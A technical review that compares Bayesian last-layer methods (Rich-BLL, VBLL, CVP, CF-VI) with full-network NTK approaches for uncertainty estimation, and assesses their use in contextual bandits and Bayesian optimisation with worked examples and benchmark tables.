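Both papers approximate the trained network as linear in its weights. If the weights change slightly, the output changes by roughly the sum of each weight's change times the derivative of the output with respect to that weight. These derivatives act as features, so a Gaussian distribution over the weight changes gives a Gaussian process. Its kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the derivatives at two inputs.

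The output is wᵀφ(x), so its derivatives with respect to the last-layer weights are simply φ(x). Let g(x) contain the derivatives with respect to all the earlier weights. If every weight has an independent prior with variance one, the NTK is

k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) + g(x)ᵀg(x′).

A Bayesian last layer keeps only the first term. With the same prior variance for every weight, its epistemic variance can't exceed the full model's, because fixing the earlier weights can only remove uncertainty.

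The full model is computationally demanding, however, because the list g(x) can have millions of entries, and the alternative is to work with an N × N kernel matrix.

### A correction that widens the prior

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues call their method Rich-BLL. It replaces g(x) with Aφ(x), where the matrix A gives the best least-squares fit at the training inputs. The kernel becomes

k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀ(I + AᵀA)φ(x′).

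This is the kernel of a Bayesian last layer whose prior covariance is I + AᵀA instead of I. The correction is therefore a wider prior on the last-layer weights, and the posterior covariance is

S = ((I + AᵀA)⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹.

The paper proves that the corrected variance is never smaller than the uncorrected variance, which is easy to see from this form. Adding AᵀA never reduces the prior variance in any direction, so the inverse of the prior covariance cannot increase and S cannot decrease.

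Suppose the feature z in the straight-line example comes from a hidden unit that computes az, and training has set a = 1. With the last-layer slope at 8/9, the derivative of the output with respect to a is 8z/9, so A has the single row (0, 8/9) and the prior variance of the slope rises from 1 to 1.79. Before any measurements, this raises the variance at z = 10 from 101 to 180. After the three measurements, it raises that variance only from 11.19 to 11.76, because the data now determine the slope much more than the prior does.

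The theorem does not show that the larger variance is more accurate. Doubling the prior variance of both weights would also satisfy the theorem and give 11.84 at z = 10. Rich-BLL instead widens the prior more in some directions than in others, according to the derivatives of the earlier layers.

The projection can also miss most of the uncertainty in those layers. Suppose the derivative with respect to one earlier weight were z². At the training inputs −1, 0 and 1, its best straight-line approximation is the constant 2/3, so Rich-BLL would use 2/3 at z = 10, where the derivative is 100. The corrected variance there would still round to 11.19, while the NTK with this one extra feature would give 2,434.

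The paper's error bound allows for this, because the bound is small only if the approximation is accurate at both the training and the test inputs. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues found that a few directions account for most of the NTK in their networks, but they acknowledge that the last-layer features may not capture those directions.

Rich-BLL can't undo feature collapse either. Its variance depends only on φ(x), so two inputs with the same features get the same variance even if their derivatives g(x) differ.

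The correction needs the derivatives for the training examples only once, and a random projection compresses them so the computer never has to store A. Prediction then takes no more computation than with an ordinary last layer. Fitting can also use a random subset of the data, with an error bound that shrinks with the square root of the subset's size and does not grow with N.

### Do the larger variances improve calibration?

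Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compared Rich-BLL with the plain last layer on five regression datasets, using the same small trained network for both. The table gives the test NLL, averaged over 20 runs.

| Method | Boston | Concrete | Energy | Power | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain last layer | 2.78 | 3.39 | 0.92 | 2.82 | 1.03 |
| Rich-BLL | 2.61 | 3.10 | 0.75 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| Rich-BLL, 40% of the data | 2.62 | 3.10 | 0.78 | 2.78 | 1.01 |
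| VBLL | 2.75 | 3.19 | 0.74 | 2.78 | 1.05 |
| Ensemble | 2.48 | 3.15 | 0.94 | 2.75 | 0.98 |

Rich-BLL beat the plain last layer on all five datasets. Since both models share a network and its mean predictions, the gain comes from the variances. The gain on Boston is uncertain because, in a separate test of subset sizes, Rich-BLL's NLL was between 2.79 and 2.83, no better than the plain last layer's.

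The paper describes tuning the noise variance but not the prior variance, so a plain last layer with a wider prior might have gained as much. Fiedler and Lucia's extrapolation test showed how much the prior variance can matter.

Rich-BLL was also better at distinguishing white wines from the red wines in its training data, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.88 for the plain last layer. VBLL reached 0.95.

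The largest differences came from a test of exploration called the wheel bandit. At each step, a program is given a point in a disc and chooses one of five actions. One action gives a large reward, but only in a small region, so a program that becomes certain too early may never find that reward. The score is the reward lost through poor choices, scaled so that random choice scores 100. In the hardest version, the plain last layer scored 55.8, Rich-BLL 21.8 and VBLL 24.4. In the easiest, they scored 1.20, 0.48 and 0.46.

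VBLL has no distribution over the earlier layers, yet it nearly matched Rich-BLL on the bandit, on wine detection and on two of the regression datasets. The plain last layer's poor scores may therefore be due to its prior or the way the network learned its features, so they don't show that a distribution over the last layer is insufficient.

On CIFAR-10, Rich-BLL lowered the ECE from 0.046 to 0.029 and the NLL from 0.58 to 0.56, and raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.88 to 0.91. Dropout throughout the network, which averages several passes with randomly disabled units, had a much lower NLL (0.31) and ECE (0.013). In this test, the last-layer methods used fixed prior and noise settings, and Rich-BLL computed its class probabilities from 50 random draws.

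### The free-energy argument for the last layer

Wilson and colleagues first compare the last-layer kernel φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) with the full NTK theoretically, using free energy, which is the negative log marginal likelihood, so lower is better. They assume that the network has random, untrained weights and that the targets are independent draws from a standard Gaussian, unrelated to the inputs. They take the limit where the number of training points and the width of every layer grow towards infinity in fixed proportions.

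In this limit, with Gaussian inputs, the free energy per training point has a lower bound of (1 + log 2π)/2, or about 1.42. This is the average NLL of a model that predicts a standard Gaussian for every target, which is the correct prediction here. When the layers are much wider than the number of training points, both kernels can approach the bound if the prior has the right scale and the noise variance σ² is below 1.

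The last layer loses in only one regime, when there are far more training points than features. The full NTK can still approach the bound, but the free energy of the last-layer kernel tends to

½(1/σ² + log σ² + log 2π).

For σ² = 0.5 this is 1.57, only slightly above the bound, but for σ² = 0.01 it is 48.6. The cause is the limited rank of the last-layer kernel. When the number of targets is much larger than the rank, nearly all the variation in the targets has to be modelled as noise. This is common in practice. For example, a 50-layer network for ImageNet has 2,048 features and is trained on 1.28 million images, or 625 images per feature.

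Wilson and colleagues then trained networks and recomputed both free energies, using each trained network's predictions as the mean of the Gaussian process. The last layer's free energy eventually fell below that of the full NTK. The same happened on synthetic data, two image datasets and several regression datasets. They conclude that the last layer's disadvantage may be an artefact of random initialisation.

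This is weak evidence about uncertainty. Once the network fits the training targets almost exactly, the data-fit term of the free energy is close to zero, so what remains is mainly ½ log det(K + σ²I). The NTK's kernel matrix is the last layer's matrix plus another that can't reduce this determinant. With the same prior scale, the last layer therefore gets the lower free energy automatically, and a model with no epistemic uncertainty would get an even lower one. In the three-point example, if the mean already passed through every point, removing all uncertainty about the line would lower the free energy by 2.38.

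The theory also can't show which kernel learns real patterns better, because its targets contain no such patterns. The experiments on trained networks are more informative.

### Last layer against full network in practice

To make the comparison on large networks, Wilson and colleagues sample from both models:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the trained weights, either in the last layer only or throughout the network.
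2. Starting from these weights, train the linear approximation to fit the training targets or, for classification, the trained network's own outputs.
3. Repeat this several times, and measure the uncertainty by how much the resulting predictions differ.

Gradient descent doesn't move the weights in directions that have no effect on the training outputs, so the copies keep their different starting values in those directions. The trained copies are draws from the posterior in the limit of zero noise variance.

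With more training examples than features, that limit could leave the last layer with no uncertainty, just as two exact measurements determine a straight line. In practice, many features are nearly redundant, and training stops before the weights along the weakest directions have converged, so the last-layer uncertainties in these tests depend partly on when training stops. They also come from random draws, so the tests don't directly assess the closed-form predictions of a Bayesian last layer.

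The last-layer model had a lower NLL than the full-network model on seven of nine regression datasets and a higher NLL on the other two. Most differences were smaller than the variation between runs, but on Song, which used the largest network in the comparison, the last-layer model's NLL was clearly lower (0.397 compared with 0.646). The ECEs were nearly identical, which is unsurprising because each model's prior scale was chosen to minimise ECE on validation data.

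The main classification scores are AUROCs, which measure how well ranking by the variance of the predicted class's probability separates correct predictions from mistakes or from OOD images. The table gives the results for 50-layer networks.

| Dataset | Mistakes, full network | Mistakes, last layer | OOD, full network | OOD, last layer | Time, full network | Time, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
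| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.922 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 7.6 min | 0.6 min |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.770 | 0.826 | 0.792 | 0.838 | 7.4 min | 0.6 min |
| SVHN | 0.910 | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.904 | 92 min | 5 min |
| ImageNet | 0.813 | 0.811 | 0.796 | 0.773 | 22.0 hours | 10.7 hours |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that neither model is consistently better. Their results support this for detecting mistakes, but the OOD results somewhat favour the full network. Their other uncertainty score, mutual information, measures how much the sampled predictions disagree. With that score, the full network detected OOD images better in seven of eight tests. The largest gaps, of about 5%, were for a small five-layer network, but some were tiny, and the image results have no error bars.

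The language test used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The AUROC for detecting mistakes was 0.823 for the last layer and 0.842 for the full network, a difference within the variation across five runs. The last layer took 0.26 hours and 21 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.55 hours and 71 gigabytes for the full network.

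### How far do the two papers conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from different treatments of the prior. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues argue that the last layer's variance is too small when both models use the same prior variance. Wilson and colleagues choose a separate scale for each model in their regression tests, and their ranking scores don't change if all the variances double.

Their own settings suggest that the last layer needs this adjustment. In a one-dimensional example, they used a prior variance of 2,000 for the last layer and 200 for the full network, to suit the scale of the problem. The last layer is quite possibly too certain under a shared prior, and a single constant may correct most of the error.

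A constant multiplier can't explain Rich-BLL's better AUROCs, however, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A different prior variance could. For a prior variance α, the posterior covariance is

S = α(I + (α/σ²)ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹,

so if σ² is fixed, changing α also changes how the variance at one input compares with the variance at another. The benchmarks in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* include neither a plain last layer with a tuned α nor the full NTK. They therefore can't show whether the correction captures information from the earlier layers or just supplies a better prior.

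A direct test would use one trained backbone, tune the prior scale separately for the plain last layer, Rich-BLL and the full NTK, then compare their NLL and interval coverage on familiar inputs, in gaps in the training data and on OOD inputs. Until someone runs this test, the evidence favours a tuned last layer for ranking likely mistakes on familiar inputs, where the full network's extra computation brought no consistent gain. The evidence is less clear for OOD inputs.

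### Distributions over more layers

Both ICML papers study uncertainty around a single trained network. A distribution over the backbone's weights can also improve the predictions themselves, by averaging over different sets of features. This may partly explain why sampling all the weights helped so much in Ober and colleagues' test on face photographs. But the ordinary network in that test was badly overconfident, so widening its predictions would probably have produced some of the gain.

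Harrison and colleagues also proposed a version of VBLL with variational features, which has a distribution over the backbone's weights as well as the last layer's. The last-layer calculation still has a closed form for any one setting of the backbone's weights, but averaging over those weights requires sampling them and running the network several times.

Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*, avoid these repeated passes. Their method, Calibrated Variance Propagation (CVP), starts from a network with an independent Gaussian distribution for every weight, and passes a mean and a variance through each layer. If a weight has mean μ and variance s, and its input has mean m and variance v, their product has mean μm and variance

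(s + μ²)v + sm².

For example, with μ = 2, s = 0.1, m = 3 and v = 0.5, the variance is 2.05 + 0.90 = 2.95. A Bayesian last layer treats the features as exact, so v is zero and the variance is only 0.90.

CVP uses exact formulas for the mean and variance after each activation function, and an approximation for layers that normalise their inputs. It treats the values it propagates as independent, and errors accumulate with depth. To correct for these errors, it multiplies the variance by a constant at several points in the network and fits these constants on held-out data. It still computes the final class probabilities from random draws of the scores, but it runs the network only once, which takes two to three times the computation of an ordinary pass.

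The table compares CVP with two other uses of the same trained distribution. One sets every weight to its mean and applies temperature scaling, and the other averages four random draws of the weights.

| Dataset | Measure | Mean weights, temperature scaling | Four draws | CVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | NLL | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| ImageNet | ECE | 1.34% | 1.60% | 1.40% |
| CIFAR-100 | NLL | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
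| CIFAR-100 | ECE | 2.80% | 1.99% | 1.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | NLL | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 1.11% | 1.21% | 0.91% |

CVP had the lowest NLL on all three datasets, although temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE on ImageNet. CVP also helped the classifier decide when to decline: on CIFAR-100, it could answer 45.1% of cases with an error rate of 0.5%, compared with 37.4% for the temperature-scaled network. These image tests include no Bayesian last layer, so they don't show how much of the gain requires a distribution over every layer.

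*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* takes a smaller step beyond a linear output. Its method, CF-VI, puts a distribution on the weights of one hidden layer of rectified linear units and keeps the output weights fixed. The nonlinearity makes the output non-Gaussian, so its mean and variance no longer fully describe it.

CF-VI instead works with the characteristic function, which is the average of exp(itX) over a random quantity X, as a function of the real number t, where i is the square root of −1. This function determines the distribution of X. The characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their characteristic functions, so CF-VI can combine the hidden units by multiplication. An inverse Fourier transform then recovers the density of each output. The training bound has a closed form for several target distributions, including the Gaussian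 and the Gamma. For classification, CF-VI optimises a looser bound like VBLL's.

The paper compared several output layers on the same frozen image features.

| Output layer | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.56% | 0.782 | 2.50% | 0.169 |
| VBLL | 5.43% | 0.818 | 1.88% | 0.154 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 29.29% | 1.109 | 1.32% | 0.149 |
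| CF-VI | 3.14% | 0.790 | 2.45% | 0.173 |

CF-VI had the lowest ECE on CIFAR-100, but both linear Bayesian layers did better on CIFAR-10. Last-layer Laplace had the best scores on CIFAR-10 and by far the worst on CIFAR-100, as it did for ECE in Harrison and colleagues' tests. This again suggests its prior did not suit the larger number of classes.

The exact calculation matters most for rare events. In a model of French car insurance claims, a Gaussian approximation to the network's output underestimated the probability of a very large claim from a high-risk driver by a factor of about 10⁸. An estimate from 1,000 random draws had an error of similar size, and sampling needed about 10¹¹ draws to agree with CF-VI. These errors are measured against the fitted model's probability, not the true frequency of such claims. On held-out claims, CF-VI's NLL was 0.115 per claim lower than VBLL's.

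On eight regression datasets, CF-VI had an average NLL rank of 2.75 among eight methods, while VBLL's was 6.88. But the VBLL baseline seems to have trained poorly. Its NLL on Power was 4.17, far worse than in tests by Harrison and colleagues or by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues.

The same benchmark includes a method with distributions over the weights of both hidden layers, which passes means and variances through the network much as CVP does. Its average rank was 2.75, the same as CF-VI's with one Bayesian layer, so the second Bayesian layer brought no overall advantage. Both methods treat the hidden units as independent. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* calls this its greatest limitation, because correlations between units matter for uncertainty on OOD inputs.

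## Do the uncertainties help a system choose what to try next?

The uncertainties help on problems that need exploration, although some of the benefit comes from better mean predictions and from functions that are easier to optimise. Bayesian last layers have their clearest advantage when there are many inputs, or when the distance between inputs poorly predicts how similar their results are. With only a few continuous inputs, a standard Gaussian process is usually as good.

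### How choosing differs from predicting

Calibration scores such as ECE usually average over test cases that resemble the training data. A system that makes choices also needs to estimate how good its untried options might be. Suppose a program has tried option A thousands of times, with an average reward of 5. It has never tried option B, but its model predicts a mean reward of 4. If the standard deviation of that prediction is 2, B has a 31% chance of being better than A. If it is 0.2, the chance is less than one in a million. A calibration test on the existing data can't determine which standard deviation is right, because all the data come from A.

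Each choice also determines what data the model gets next. With the smaller standard deviation, the program would never try B, so it would never collect the data that could correct the mistake. Riquelme and colleagues point out that an approximate posterior can look accurate here, even though the program may already have lost a lot of reward. The approximate posterior agrees with the exact one about A, where data are plentiful, and both stay close to the prior for B.

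Contextual bandits are a simple version of this problem, in which the program observes a reward only for the action it chooses. For example, a website uses a visitor's history (the context) to pick an advert, then records whether the visitor clicks on it. Regret is the reward lost compared with always choosing the action with the highest expected reward. Cumulative regret is the total loss over the whole run, and simple regret is the loss near the end.

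Bayesian optimisation, the search for good settings of a slow procedure, poses the same problem. An acquisition function uses the predictions of the fast model (the surrogate) to score each possible input, and the program tries the input with the highest score. A common score is expected improvement, the average amount by which a result would beat the best so far, counting worse results as zero. If the best result so far is 5, option B has an expected improvement of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 2, and almost zero with a standard deviation of 0.2.

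### Why the program draws random weights

Thompson sampling is another way to choose. The program draws one set of last-layer weights w from the posterior, computes wᵀφ(x) for every option, picks the option with the highest value, and updates the posterior with the result. In the example, it would at first have a 31% chance of choosing B.

The program draws random weights to explore, not to estimate the mean and variance of each output, which it can compute exactly. A draw takes little computation, about 131,000 multiplications with 512 features and a Cholesky factor of S. The program can then score every option with the same weights.

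Thompson sampling should use the same draw of the weights to score every option. In the three-point example, suppose we want the largest output and can choose z = 2 or z = 3. Choosing z = 3 is better unless the slope is negative, which has a probability of 0.4%, so Thompson sampling picks z = 2 in 0.4% of draws. If we instead drew the two outputs independently from their own predictive distributions, we would pick z = 2 in 24% of draws. Each output would still have the correct variance, but most of this exploration would be wasted.

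### Neural Linear bandits

In 2018, Riquelme and colleagues tested Thompson sampling with many approximate posteriors. Neural Linear, their Bayesian regression on a network's features, used two hidden layers of 100 units and retrained them every 20 steps. The table gives cumulative regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, averaged over 50 runs. All the methods used their default settings.

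| Method | Mushroom | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Jester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Linear | 2.22 | 0.91 | 29.91 | 11.44 | 75.43 |
| Ordinary network, always picks the highest prediction | 6.68 | 2.85 | 27.74 | 12.73 | 69.93 |
| Network with an independent Gaussian for every weight | 3.57 | 12.61 | 58.19 | 22.55 | 71.43 |
| Gaussian process | 11.49 | 3.92 | 46.25 | 3.18 | 74.95 |
| Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs | 2.37 | 7.34 | 34.00 | 5.66 | 61.87 |

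Neural Linear had about two thirds less regret than the ordinary network on Mushroom and Statlog, but did slightly worse on Covertype and Jester. Riquelme and colleagues note that some of these problems need little exploration. The Gaussian process was at a disadvantage because it stopped adding data after 1,000 observations to limit computation.

The network with a distribution over every weight did worse than Neural Linear on four of the five datasets. Riquelme and colleagues explain that such methods learn the features and the uncertainty together, so they must make decisions while both are only partly trained. Neural Linear's uncertainty is always exact for its current features.

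But a more accurate posterior does not always lead to better decisions. Riquelme and colleagues compared the exact posterior with two diagonal approximations in a test with 20 linear reward functions. One approximation kept the correct variance for each weight but dropped the correlations, and it did badly as the number of weights grew. The other kept only the diagonal of the inverse covariance, which gives smaller variances, and it had lower regret than the exact posterior.

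Two weights that each have a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.9 show why. Their difference has a variance of only 0.2. Dropping the correlation raises that variance to 2, so the program often acts on combinations of weights that the data have nearly ruled out. The approximation based on the inverse covariance gives 0.38 instead. For regression on fixed features, a diagonal VBLL converges to this narrower approximation, so the VBLL's overconfidence may do less harm in bandits than its calibration scores suggest.

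### VBLL on the wheel bandit

Riquelme and colleagues designed the wheel bandit, the disc task also used to test Rich-BLL, to require exploration. The disc has a radius of 1, and one safe action always gives a reward of about 1.2. Each of the other four actions gives about 50 in its own quarter of the outer ring, beyond radius δ, and about 1.0 everywhere else. At δ = 0.95, each high-reward region covers 2.4% of the disc. A program that tried one of these four actions at random points would need about 41 attempts on average to find its high reward, and each failed attempt would earn only about 0.2 less than the safe action.

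Harrison and colleagues used VBLL regression with Thompson sampling and compared it with the best methods from the 2018 study. The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random. Simple regret covers the last 500 steps, and the best baseline can differ between cells.

| δ | Share of disc with a high reward | VBLL, cumulative | Best baseline, cumulative | VBLL, simple | Best baseline, simple |
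|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.46 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 0.89 | 1.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.54 | 4.32 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 4.82 | 8.99 | 4.16 | 4.08 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 24.44 | 37.77 | 21.05 | 25.42 |

VBLL's cumulative regret was about half to two thirds of the best baseline's at every setting. Up to δ = 0.95, VBLL and the baselines had almost the same simple regret, so the baselines eventually chose about as well, and VBLL mainly learned to do so sooner. At δ = 0.99, VBLL was still losing about a fifth as much reward as random choice near the end.

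At δ = 0.95, the baseline with the best cumulative score was a linear model with no neural network. The default Neural Linear method scored 11.42. Like VBLL, it has a distribution over the last layer only, so VBLL's advantage must come from how it trains the features, its prior and noise settings, or other differences between the 2018 and 2024 implementations, which the experiment does not separate.

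### Updating the last layer after each result

Retraining a whole network after every new result is slow. Brunzema, Jordahn and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization via Continual Variational Last Layer Training*, alternate full VBLL training with exact updates of the last layer. Let q = S⁻¹w̄. For a new input with features φ and result y, the update is

S⁻¹ → S⁻¹ + φφᵀ/σ², q → q + φy/σ²,

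and the new mean is w̄ = Sq. With a Cholesky factor of S⁻¹, this takes about d² steps however many results the program has already seen. For fixed features, the fully optimised VBLL posterior is the exact one, so the updates and the training pursue the same objective. Unlike IBProbit's filter, the update adds no process noise, so the last layer's uncertainty can only shrink until the next full training.

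In the three-point example, suppose a fourth measurement at z = 3 gives y = 1, well below the predicted 2.67. The inverse covariance changes from diag(13, 9) to a matrix with rows (17, 12) and (12, 45), and q changes from (0, 8) to (4, 20). The slope falls from 0.89 to 0.47, and the prediction at z = 3 falls to 1.31. But the model is still a straight line, so if the true curve flattens out, the model needs new features to represent it.

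Brunzema and colleagues therefore retrain the features whenever the log predictive density of a new result is below zero. In the example it is −2.11, so the program would retrain. They rescale the results to have a variance of 1, and on that scale the log density can exceed zero only if the predictive standard deviation is below 0.40. The program therefore retrains whenever the model is still very uncertain, as well as after surprising results. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an error of more than 1.66 standard deviations triggers retraining, which would happen for about one result in ten even if the model were correct.

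This rule worked better than retraining every five steps. It greatly reduced fitting time, usually with little loss in performance, but the search stalled when it used expected improvement on a 200-input problem. Retraining at random, often at first and less often later, avoided the stall, as did Thompson sampling. Expected improvement can also get stuck when the assumed noise is too high. Lowering the noise scale in the prior from 0.01 to 0.00001 substantially improved results on another problem.

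### Comparisons with Gaussian processes

Brunzema and colleagues compared VBLL with a Gaussian process, deep kernel learning, last-layer Laplace, ensembles of five networks, and infinite-width Bayesian networks. An infinite-width network is equivalent to a Gaussian process whose kernel is fixed by the network's architecture, so it learns no features. VBLL, deep kernel learning and last-layer Laplace all used three layers of 128 units.

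*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (Li, Rudner and Wilson, 2023) made a similar comparison using expected improvement. It did not include VBLL, but it did include networks whose weights were all sampled with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). Both papers show most of their search results as curves, so the table gives rankings instead of final scores. "GP" means a Gaussian process with a standard kernel on the raw inputs.

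| Problem | Li and colleagues | Brunzema and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Branin, a test function with 2 inputs | Deep kernel learning matched the GP | GP and networks both did well |
| Hartmann, a test function with 6 inputs | GP slightly ahead of HMC | GP ahead of the baseline networks |
| Ackley, a test function with many local optima | HMC beat the GP with 10 inputs; deep kernel learning did badly | VBLL beat the GP with 2 and 5 inputs, using Thompson sampling |
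| Lunar Lander, 12 controller settings | GP did best | VBLL, last-layer Laplace and ensembles did well |
| Pest Control, 25 choices with 5 options each | Networks beat the GP | Networks beat the GP |
| Function drawn from a random network, many inputs | Infinite-width network did best, GP did badly | GP did well with expected improvement; VBLL and last-layer Laplace did best with Thompson sampling |

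A Gaussian process remains a good choice for smooth functions of a few continuous inputs. It also did best in Li and colleagues' test on mobile-phone coverage, which had 30 inputs, so the number of inputs is not the only factor in how well it performs. The Pest Control problem is difficult for a standard kernel because its inputs are categories. A prior designed to help Gaussian processes with many inputs did not help on this problem when Brunzema and colleagues tried it, and it made expected improvement perform worse.

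The two papers report different results on Lunar Lander, perhaps because Li and colleagues tested 50 settings at a time and Brunzema and colleagues tested one. Their results for Laplace approximations also differ, but Li and colleagues applied Laplace to the whole network, and it did badly in most of their single-objective tests, while Brunzema and colleagues applied it only to the last layer.

The evidence on deep kernel learning is mixed. In their reply to the criticism that it overfits, Wilson and colleagues cite the study by Li and colleagues as an example of good full-batch performance on small datasets. The reply and the study share an author. Li and colleagues do describe deep kernel learning as relatively competitive, but they rank it among the weaker methods overall.

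### What produces the advantage?

Better uncertainty only partly explains the networks' good results. Li and colleagues built hybrid surrogates that took the mean from one model and the uncertainty from another. On problems with many inputs, the best combination was usually HMC's mean with the Gaussian process's uncertainty. An infinite-width network's mean with the Gaussian process's uncertainty also beat the plain Gaussian process on a range of problems. The main exception was a task with more than 6,000 inputs, where the infinite-width network had both a better mean and better uncertainty.

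VBLL also has a computational advantage in Thompson sampling. A draw of its weights gives an ordinary neural network function, which a program can maximise by following its gradient. For the Gaussian process, Brunzema and colleagues drew values at no more than 5,000 random points and picked the highest. A 200-dimensional cube has about 10⁶⁰ corners, so these points leave almost all of it unexplored. Changing the kernel's prior made little difference to Thompson sampling on the 200-dimensional problem. The comparison would have been fairer with one of the existing methods for drawing continuous functions from a Gaussian process.

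Retraining from new random weights is a form of exploration. Brunzema and colleagues tested this by training one ordinary network, with no Bayesian layer, at each step and choosing the input with the highest prediction. This method did better than VBLL on the 200-input problem and improved slightly faster on Pest Control, but its results varied much more between runs on Branin, two-input Ackley and Lunar Lander. The last-layer distribution therefore seems to make the search more reliable, but isn't always necessary to find a good result.

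Models can also handle many inputs without learning features. Infinite-width networks, whose kernel is fixed, did best in Li and colleagues' tests with many inputs. On the Ackley function, their log marginal likelihood for 1,000 points was lower than the standard Gaussian process's with 20 inputs (−2,070 compared with −1,657), but higher with 50 (−2,316 compared with −2,789). Networks that learn features, especially ensembles, became more competitive in a longer search that started with 2,000 results. With little data, the ensembles' members had made similar predictions, which left too little uncertainty to guide exploration.

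### Starting from a language model's features

Pretraining can supply useful features before the search has produced much data. In *Fine-tuning LLMs with variational Bayesian last layer for high-dimensional Bayesian optimization*, Xiang, Xu and Lu (2025) describe each input as text, pass it to GPT-2, and put a VBLL on the resulting features. They fine-tune the language model through small added matrices and combine several versions of the model whose matrices differ in size. After each result, they multiply each version's weight by the probability density it gave to that result, so versions that predict well count for more in the combined prediction.

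On Pest Control, the cost fell from about 13.0 to 12.63 in 20 steps and to about 12.5 by step 100. Last-layer Laplace on the same language model took more than 40 steps to reach 12.63, and VBLL on a small network took nearly 120 to reach about 12.5. These figures come from five runs. Some of the gain may come from combining several models, since the combination did better than any single version on two molecule-design tasks.

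Another test was a search for molecules with a low redox potential, which matters for batteries. The same kind of last layer did badly on a language model with random weights, so pretraining helped. Updating only the last layer during the search gave results comparable to fine-tuning at every step but took a few more trials. The full method used 3.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.7 for VBLL on a small network and 16.8 for a method that samples some of the fine-tuned weights.
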